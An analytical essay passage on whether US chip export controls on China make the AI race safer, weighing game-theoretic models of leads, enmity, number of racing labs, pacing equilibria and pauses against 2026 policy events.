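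Stafford and colleagues think their model is more useful for identifying dangerous moments in a race than for choosing what gap governments should aim for. They acknowledge that when a laggard is about to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they warn against generalizing too far from the results, and suggest that it may work better to build institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying a risky technology.

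A desperate state also has options that the model leaves out. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses preventive attacks, from sabotage to military strikes. One contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that a state could attack because it feared, even mistakenly, that its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it. A wide lead would not protect the leader from such an attack and might provoke it.

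### Whether denial makes China more hostile

In the simpler formula, s = Δ/e, a rise in enmity can more than cancel the benefit of a larger lead. If denial increases the lead in capability from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raises China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the larger lead would raise safety to 0.8. Under this formula, denial makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

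There is plenty of evidence that Chinese officials resent the controls. In his September 12, 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. He wrote that his measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded two days later, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)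 reported.

Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms and technology commentator, called it contradictory to want that cooperation while trying to hold China back, in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised a similar point with the Associated Press, asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its compute.

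China protested again over the November rule on rented compute. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but said it hoped to settle the differences through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

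These statements are weak evidence about e. Governments routinely protest trade restrictions, and threatening countermeasures is very different from being willing to risk a shared disaster. In September, the two governments were planning to discuss the safety of advanced AI, so the hostile language had not ended contact.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more direct sign of enmity, a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Somebody who meant that literally would have an e very close to 1. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and prominent Chinese media covered the post sympathetically. Zhang, who finds the comparison abhorrent, thinks Chinese AI researchers used to feel they had a lot in common with their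 American counterparts, but are becoming angry and more radical as they learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

Even here the effect of chips is hard to isolate. In the passages Zhang quotes, Liu complains that a few companies could control the best AI while everyone else has to make do with worse systems. Other disputes add to the resentment. In July, after reports that Washington might sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

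Researchers have tried to isolate the trade war's effect on Chinese public opinion, but their work concerns tariffs, not chip controls. Sha, in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, argues that the trade war of 2018 increased anti-Americanism in China. The study uses surveys of trust in Americans from 2012 to 2018 to compare places that were more and less exposed to trade with the United States. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, used three survey experiments in China to test whether American protectionism reduces support for trade in general. Chip controls affect far fewer people's jobs than tariffs do, and the Chinese leadership's view of an American victory in AI need not follow public opinion. These studies make it plausible that economic restrictions cause resentment, but we cannot use them to estimate how much chip denial has raised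 e.

The opposing view is that China's enmity would be high whatever the United States did about chips. The Chinese state was already investing heavily in its own chip industry when the October 2022 controls began. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot against China, a habit Zhang traces back to the Maoist period. Lee says that each government wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology, which gives China a reason to fear an American lead even without new controls. Hostility is high on the American side too. In a May 2026 survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, and the polling company YouGov, Americans saw China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner.

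How bad an American victory would be for China also depends on what the winner could do. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection with Mueller's paper, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, China could lose the race and still be safe from invasion, and e should be well below 1. But this affects the race only if Chinese leaders believe it. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins" gives them a reason to doubt it, as does any argument for chip denial that promises a lasting American advantage. Enmity could therefore rise because of both the controls and the way American leaders justify them.

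If enmity is already close to its maximum, denial cannot raise it much further, and the two models have different implications for denial. Under s = Δ/e, almost any increase in the lead then makes the leader safer, which supports denial. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a very hostile laggard gambles even when its chance of winning is tiny. When e is 0.95, the one-period rule has it deploy at any performance above 0.116, a level at which it would win less than 1% of the time. Assuming China is hostile anyway therefore answers the objection that denial provokes it, but makes near-complete denial more important.

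## The view that American labs race mainly against one another

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states, and Amodei's argument about spending a two-year lead also involves only the United States and China, so neither includes a second American developer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, the racers are development teams, and the Δ in s = Δ/e is the best team's lead over the second-best, whatever country they work in. If Anthropic were slightly ahead of OpenAI and well ahead of every Chinese company, Δ would be its lead over OpenAI. Chip denial could then set the Chinese companies back another year without giving Anthropic any more room to be careful.

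The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. The safety argument for denying China chips is about the race between the superpowers. Critics can object that most of the pressure to cut corners comes from the race among the companies, which chip controls barely affect.

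### How close the leading developers are

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines the results of several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On September 9, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, at about 40% of the cost per task. OpenAI's previous best model was 6 points lower, so a single release closed the gap. In version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis gave both leaders 53 points and Meta's best model 48.

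Chinese models were further behind. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42, the third-highest score among open-weight models. The two ahead of it, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese, so the best Chinese model trailed the leaders by at most 11 points.

The gaps were smaller in April. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), OpenAI's best model scored 60, 3 points ahead of Google's and Anthropic's best models and 6 points ahead of the two best Chinese models. The index has changed since, so these scores are not comparable with September's.

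Other estimates measure the gap with China in months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Interconnects' July newsletter post *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

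Two developers with equal test scores may not be equally capable. A benchmark result is like a racer's score in the race model, which precautions lower, so a developer that used its whole lead for safety would appear level with its closest rival. By the same reasoning, if Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, they are further behind in capability than in test scores.

Even so, it seems unlikely that any American developer has a large hidden lead over the others. OpenAI was first on the index in April and shared first place in September. By November its newest model ranked second, and Google was releasing models more and more often, according to headlines from Artificial Analysis (2026).

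### A leader with rivals at home and abroad

A single value of e poorly describes a race with both American and Chinese rivals. The rule below extends the formula s = Δ/e to rivals with different enmities. Armstrong and colleagues did not publish this extension.

Suppose the leader has several rivals. Write Δᵢ for its lead over rival i and eᵢ for that rival's enmity. Each rival faces the same decision as the single laggard in the original model, and accepts defeat as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δᵢ/eᵢ. The leader needs all of its rivals to accept defeat, so its safety is the smallest of these ratios:

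s = min(Δᵢ/eᵢ),

or complete safety if every ratio is above 1.

Suppose an American leader has one American rival and one Chinese rival. The American rival trails by only 0.05 in capability, but its enmity is just 0.1, so it allows the leader a safety of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The Chinese rival trails by 0.3, but its enmity is 0.9, so it allows only 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. The Chinese rival therefore sets the limit, and the risk of disaster is 67%.

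Now suppose that chip denial lowers the Chinese rival's capability and nothing else changes.

| Lead over the Chinese rival | Safety the Chinese rival allows | Safety the American rival allows | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |

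Denying chips to China helps until the lead over the Chinese rival reaches 0.45. Beyond that point the American rival sets the limit, and further denial has no effect, even if it removes the Chinese rival from the race.

How soon chip denial stops raising the leader's safety depends heavily on the enmity between American developers. If that enmity were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the American rival would limit the leader's safety to 0.2 from the start, and widening the lead over China beyond 0.3 would not raise it. The American rival sets the limit from the start at any enmity above 0.15.

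Enmity between companies may be low. Bova and colleagues suggest that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first is not a huge advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy the firm depends on. Ferguson, by contrast, compares the five leading American companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. When Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, OpenAI was not among them. Anthropic presented the project as a precaution, but Ferguson considers it a threat to Anthropic's rivals.

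That is one historian's reading of a company's motives, and it would be hard to turn into a value of e. A developer that wants to win because it thinks its rivals are careless may still have low enmity, since it might be content to lose to a careful competitor.

In the extended rule, treating all American developers as one player is the same as setting the enmity between them to zero. With e = 0, an American rival never undercuts the leader, because it is just as happy for the leader to win, so only the Chinese rival matters. American officials may well be indifferent to which American company wins, but the companies and their investors are not.

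Two American developers that were exactly level would take no precautions at any enmity above zero, whatever happened in China. Low enmity therefore leads to some precautions only if one developer is ahead.

In the original model, a rival's reckless threats can keep a leader's safety below Δ/e. The American rival could also make such threats. They could hold the leader's safety as low as 0.05, which is its lead over that rival, no matter how friendly the rival is. Denying chips to China would not change that.

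But denial and better relations between American labs can complement each other. If the American rival's enmity fell from 0.1 to 0.05, that rival would no longer limit the leader's safety. The Chinese rival would then set the limit at every lead up to 0.9, so denial would become useful again over that whole range.

### What happens when there are more racers

More racers make a race closer even if nobody becomes more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's capability is drawn at random, up to a maximum of μ. When μ is 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, because the highest two of a larger number of draws tend to be closer together.

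When all teams know one another's capabilities and μ is at least as large as e, the average risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams give 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. Five teams give 1 − 2/6 + 1/192, or about 67%.

By these numbers, excluding China from the race would reduce the risk much less if several American labs are also racing. If the United States and China were the only two racers, excluding China would leave a single team with no reason to cut corners, and the risk would fall from 42% to zero. With five American teams and one Chinese team, the same formula gives a fall from 72% to 67%. That calculation assumes the Chinese team is as likely as any other to be in front. Since Chinese developers are behind, excluding them would probably reduce the risk even less.

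Models differ on how the number of racers affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two racers are the worst case and that adding more makes them less reckless. Each player in his model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning, but if any player goes past an unknown critical point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The overall risk therefore depends only on the least restricted technology.

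In one of his examples, each player values victory a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. Decisiveness is high enough that a player whose technology is 1% more powerful than a single rival's has about a 57% chance of beating that rival. The table compares the risk in this example's best equilibrium with the risk in the Armstrong model.

| Number of racers | Armstrong and colleagues (μ = 2, e = 1) | Polborn |
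|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 61% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 32% |

The results differ because Polborn's players all start with the same ability, so adding players does not shrink anyone's lead. With more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to be enough to win, while the harm from a catastrophe stays almost the same.

Polborn also finds that all players end up with the same restrictions, and that only the player most eager to win determines how strict these can be. If that player is Chinese, weakening it might make American developers more careful too. If it is American, chip controls target the wrong player. But his model has no leaders or laggards, so it cannot represent a policy that holds one player back without removing it.

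### Speed, safety and the number of firms

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts everyone, but slows the firm down.

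When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. The industry then moves faster, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives is higher. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions cost nothing to impose, so this effect could not appear.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms below which each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. When there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that they do so because a firm cannot escape a catastrophe by leaving the race.

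A small example shows how this works. The numbers are only illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose three equal firms are racing, and AGI will arrive with a 60% risk of doom even if one of them drops out. Winning safely is worth 10 and doom costs each firm 5. A firm that races expects

(1/3 × 0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 5) = 1.33 − 3 = −1.67.

A firm that drops out loses its chance of winning but still bears its share of the catastrophic risk, so its expected payoff is −3. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0, but does better by racing than by dropping out while the others continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money.

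Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In races below the critical size, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk of doom, but in larger races the risk rises. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat the racers as firms and do not model export controls, but denying China chips could plausibly affect both the number of firms and their resources. If a Chinese company counts as a competitor, pushing it out of the race makes the industry less fragmented. Yet advanced chips are in short supply, so some that China cannot buy will go to American developers instead. If the industry is above the critical size, those extra chips make doom more likely.

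Some AI executives warn publicly about catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the technology, which the model helps explain, according to UChicago Harris. If these executives really expect AGI to leave them worse off and race only because others are racing, the industry has already passed the cutoff. But executives have other reasons to issue warnings, and many say they expect enormous benefits.

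### How much faster three labs race

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to measure speed in months, for three American labs. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months.

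Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The danger grows with both the level of capability and the speed at which it rises, while safety research gradually reduces it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the others keep what their businesses would be worth without the prize.

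Arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Consider a lab deciding whether to take one month longer. The delay is worth it only if it lowers the danger, added up over the whole period, by enough. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground by slowing down, so the only cost is having to wait for the profits, and a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing lab needs a reduction of at least

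Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The racing lab's requirement is 33 times the common rule's.

The difference has two causes. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. It also hopes to take the prize from its rivals, although somebody will win it however fast they all go. The table shows the results when the labs race and when Gan changes one feature of the race.

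| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

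Removing the contest, by making the prize independent of speed, lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But the share of the problem attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

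The two causes strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is freer to pursue the prize, and the prize gives it more reason to go dangerously fast.

The model includes no Chinese developers, so these labs race hard without any foreign rival. Gan's calculation with a 12-month limit suggests how a lead over China might fit in. If the United States led China by 12 months and all three labs agreed to use that time to go slower, the risk would fall from 75% to 47%. Without an agreement, the labs would still finish in 18 months, because any lab that slowed down would fall behind the others. They would not use the extra time that chip denial is supposed to provide.

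The same table gives a rough idea of the benefit of excluding China. If a Chinese lab joined as a fourth equal racer, the risk would rise from 75% to 81%, so keeping it out would avoid an increase of 6 percentage points. A common rule among the other three labs would reduce the risk by 69 points. A weaker Chinese lab would probably add less danger than an equal one, unless it took fewer precautions.

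Gan finds that if all the labs immediately published everything they learned about capability, none could get ahead of the others, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese developers could read the same publications, which would shrink the American lead that chip controls protect. Gan acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of his calculations.

### How far to trust the 18 and 69 months

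Gan takes his assumptions of 18 months and a 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chooses the contest sensitivity, κ, so that three labs devote half their compute to capability research, as they do in the scenario. He therefore uses the model to work out how strong the contest must be to explain a speed he has already chosen, not to predict how fast labs race.

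The 75% figure is also at the high end. When Gan uses 25% instead, the contest explains 69% of the gap if he removes it first, 20% if he removes it second and 44% on average. The danger that labs impose on one another then matters more than the prize. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and ignoring the danger to others are enough to make labs race faster than the scenario assumes.

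Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the probability of catastrophe. Gan argues, reasonably, that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than these estimates, but his claims about the contest therefore depend on a view of the danger that many researchers do not share. The fit also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

The labs are also identical, so none starts with a lead, and the model cannot show whether a leader would give up some of its lead for safety. Each lab picks a research share at the start and keeps it, although a real developer would react to a rival's new release within weeks. The labs earn nothing from customers during the race, which leaves out one reason to keep releasing better models and one reason to use compute for something other than research.

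The comparison between racing and a common rule is more robust than the exact numbers. If the full-speed period is 36 months, the common rule still extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. Raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the racing labs respond by putting the other 75% into capability research. Gan therefore doubts that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, will slow the race.

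### Why the race with China may still matter more

Supporters of chip denial can accept that the American labs are close together and still argue that the Chinese rival matters more. The extended rule weighs a rival's distance against its enmity. In the example, China was the more distant of the two rivals, but it set the limit because its enmity was nine times as high. An American developer that loses to another American developer loses money and influence, while a government that loses to a hostile state may think it is losing its independence.

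Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept at least a 10% risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country only months behind on AGI might stay behind for good. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it is "game over" if the United States does not win in AI. A company that loses to a competitor could go bankrupt, but few people would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe to prevent that.

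Governments also affect the domestic race because they could make rules that bind all American developers at once, but rivalry with China makes them reluctant to do so. Ferguson reports that President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, 2026 creating a voluntary system for checking advanced models before release. He postponed it at the last moment, saying that the United States was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". In June he signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

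Opponents of regulation make the same case to voters. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, argues that AI rules would help China gain global superiority. It raised more than $125 million in a year.

If fear of China stops Washington from regulating the domestic race, a larger lead over China could make regulation easier, so chip denial could improve safety indirectly. Ferguson also thinks that calming the geopolitical race, which he considers the more dangerous one, would reduce the pressure on American companies. But he proposes doing so through an arms control agreement with China, and he fears that a growing American advantage could provoke Beijing to act against Taiwan first.

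Trump's remark also counts against the idea that a lead makes regulation easier. He said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, not that the race was too close to allow safety checks. Wanting to stay ahead would be just as much a reason with a larger lead.

There is less evidence that the public puts the race with China first. The American Compass survey found that Americans mostly see China as a rival or an adversary. But in polls that Ferguson cites, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing, 76% thought it needed regulation, and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more regulation. Many Americans evidently distrust China and still want the government to restrain AI companies at home.

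## The view that shared danger restrains racers more than a lead does

Fear of the technology can restrain companies and governments as well as voters, but it plays only a small part in s = Δ/e. A racer that dreads a disaster has a low e, yet the formula still gives two tied racers no safety unless neither minds losing. In some other models, tied racers can hold back because a disaster would ruin them all, and a wider lead sometimes makes this restraint harder to achieve.

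### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g. Since g is below 1, the capability of a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds the threshold.

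There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on where the frontier is, not on how fast it is moving, so the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

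Before any disaster, a firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Raising a firm's capability by 0.01 raises its profit by about α% and lowers its rival's by about β%. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

The choice between racing and pacing then comes down to comparing growth with risk. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and both firms start level and exactly on it. If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold, it grows at g(α − β) without risk. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate and costs λ in risk, so both firms prefer joint pacing when

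λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If the rival is going to race anyway, slowing down costs more. The firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth and gets nothing back, because its rival does not slow down in return. Slowing alone makes sense only when

λ > (1 − g)α.

For hazards that rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant hazard that would cause the same loss from racing. Their Theorem 1 divides races into three regions at the two cut-offs. The middle column of the table gives the cut-offs for one of their examples, in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

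| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing. Firms that start level on the threshold never pace for good |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle region, each firm slows down only if it expects the other to. This resembles the two-by-two example with low enmity, where mutual care and mutual haste were both equilibria.

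### What the leader does as its lead grows

The pacing equilibrium also covers the case where one firm is ahead. The follower races, which adds no danger because it is behind the frontier. The leader goes a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold and then waits. If the threshold reaches the leader before the follower does, the leader moves with the threshold until the follower catches up. The two firms then hold back together.

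In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the threshold, its lead is 0.1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Continuing to race is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. Waiting for the follower is worth 0.370 if the follower then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start again.

Fudenberg and Koh draw the leader's choices in a phase diagram, with the frontier's distance above the threshold on one axis and the gap between the firms on the other. Racing increases the distance and leaves the gap unchanged, while pausing shrinks both. If the frontier is too far above the threshold, the leader never pauses, because the wait would be too long and dangerous throughout.

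A wide gap can have the same effect. In the middle region, a waiting leader loses more from forgone growth than it gains from avoided risk. It recovers that loss only after the follower has caught up and slowed down too, which takes longer when the gap is wider. The table gives the largest lead at which a leader on the threshold would still wait. It uses the example's profit values, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, also from the paper.

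| Hazard above the threshold | Largest lead at which the leader waits |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, since even level firms race |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 or more | Any lead |

A leader that is 0.29 ahead earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. A leader already 0.03 above the threshold waits at a hazard of 0.9 only when its lead is below about 0.08.

This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's view of a lead as a buffer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each racer chooses its safety once, so a leader needs a buffer in case a rival undercuts it. The leader in this section's model doesn't need one, because it sees every move its rival makes and can start racing again as soon as they are level. For that leader, a long lead mainly means waiting longer for a partner. It waits regardless of its lead only when the hazard is above the upper cut-off, because the danger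 alone is then reason enough.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. Firms can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. If the hazard never rises above the upper cut-off, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. It works less well if they can hide new models from each other.

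The players in this model are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms care about a disaster only as a loss of profit. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and pacing by 10%, they would prefer pacing only if racing carried a hazard above 10% a year. A government that also counted the deaths should be willing to pace at a lower hazard. It might also mind a rival's progress more than a firm does, which would mean a higher β. That would lower the first cut-off, because the government would gain more from a joint slowdown, but leave the second unchanged, because it would have no more reason to slow down alone.

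The assumption that the safety threshold moves at a fixed speed is also debatable. Some people who favour racing argue that safety research depends on having more capable systems to study. If so, a pause would slow the threshold too.

### When a state prefers a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, examines when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. Two of the seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

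Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which gives the winner a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays much the same role as enmity. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be large. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe is never worse than losing to a completely hostile rival. Here, if W is 1 and C is 3, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is three times the drop from victory to defeat.

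Write P for the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states pause, which depends on the lead, Δ, and the uncertainty, σ, through the formula given earlier. If only one state races, it gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard pauses too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

The frontrunner's condition for joining a pause is the same as the laggard's, with 1 − P in place of P. The more likely a state is to lose under a joint pause, the more it gains by breaking it, so a wider lead makes the laggard less willing to pause and the frontrunner more willing.

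With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard's condition for pausing becomes C ≥ 5.18P − 1. Two level states can both pause when C is at least 1.6. When the lead is 0.3, P is 95% and the laggard pauses only if C is at least 3.9. A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause. If the laggard races, a frontrunner with no lead pauses only if C is at least 8.9, but one with a lead of 0.2 pauses if C is at least 1.4.

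The table gives the equilibrium outcomes at these values, with the risk of catastrophe in brackets.

| Lead (Δ) | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
| 0.1 | Both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |
| 0.2 | Both race (15%) | Only the laggard races (5.7%) | Both pause (0%) |
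| 0.3 | Only the laggard races (2.7%) | Only the laggard races (2.7%) | Both pause (0%) |

When neither state fears catastrophe much (C = 1), a wide lead is useful because the frontrunner can pause and will usually still win. When both states fear it a great deal (C = 5), a modest lead is useful because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, which leaves the laggard no reason to race.

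At C = 3, the lead helps by ruling out the joint race but hurts by ruling out the joint pause. A lead of 0.1 is safer than a lead of 0.2 if the two states have more than a 62% chance of reaching a joint pause at the smaller lead.

Roussel and colleagues call the case where only the laggard races "Subversion", and the case where both outcomes are possible "Trust". They find that a smaller winner's advantage (W) and more uncertainty (σ) both make a joint pause easier. At Δ = 0, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the C needed for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect. A state that is unsure whether superintelligence is possible, or whether a small advantage would win the race, has less reason to break a pause.

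They acknowledge that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but argue that C is rising. They cite warnings by leading researchers, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, and polls of Americans. But a joint pause depends on how much the laggard fears the danger, so Chinese leaders' beliefs matter more than Americans' beliefs.

Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown in September. In the interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes this partly to opposition to American containment. He thinks China's position could well change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. On this view, C depends on experience, and a Chinese developer with weaker models might get that experience later. Denying China chips could then delay the fear that would make it willing to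 pause.

### A pact that needs a close laggard

A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a deal in which the leader offers knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power safely and checks that they are not building bombs.

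In the model, two states do research on AI. Each discovery brings a continuing benefit and has some chance of being the transformative one. The transformative discovery ends the race, giving the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and every time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on.

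The laggard accepts the pact only if it is far enough behind that a steady supply of knowledge is worth more than its chance of winning. The leader accepts only if the laggard is close enough, or its accidents harmful enough, to justify supplying that knowledge. In one example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, winning brings 1 per period and losing brings a penalty of 4. The pact then works only when the gap is two discoveries, because the laggard would rather race at a gap of one and the leader would rather race at three or more.

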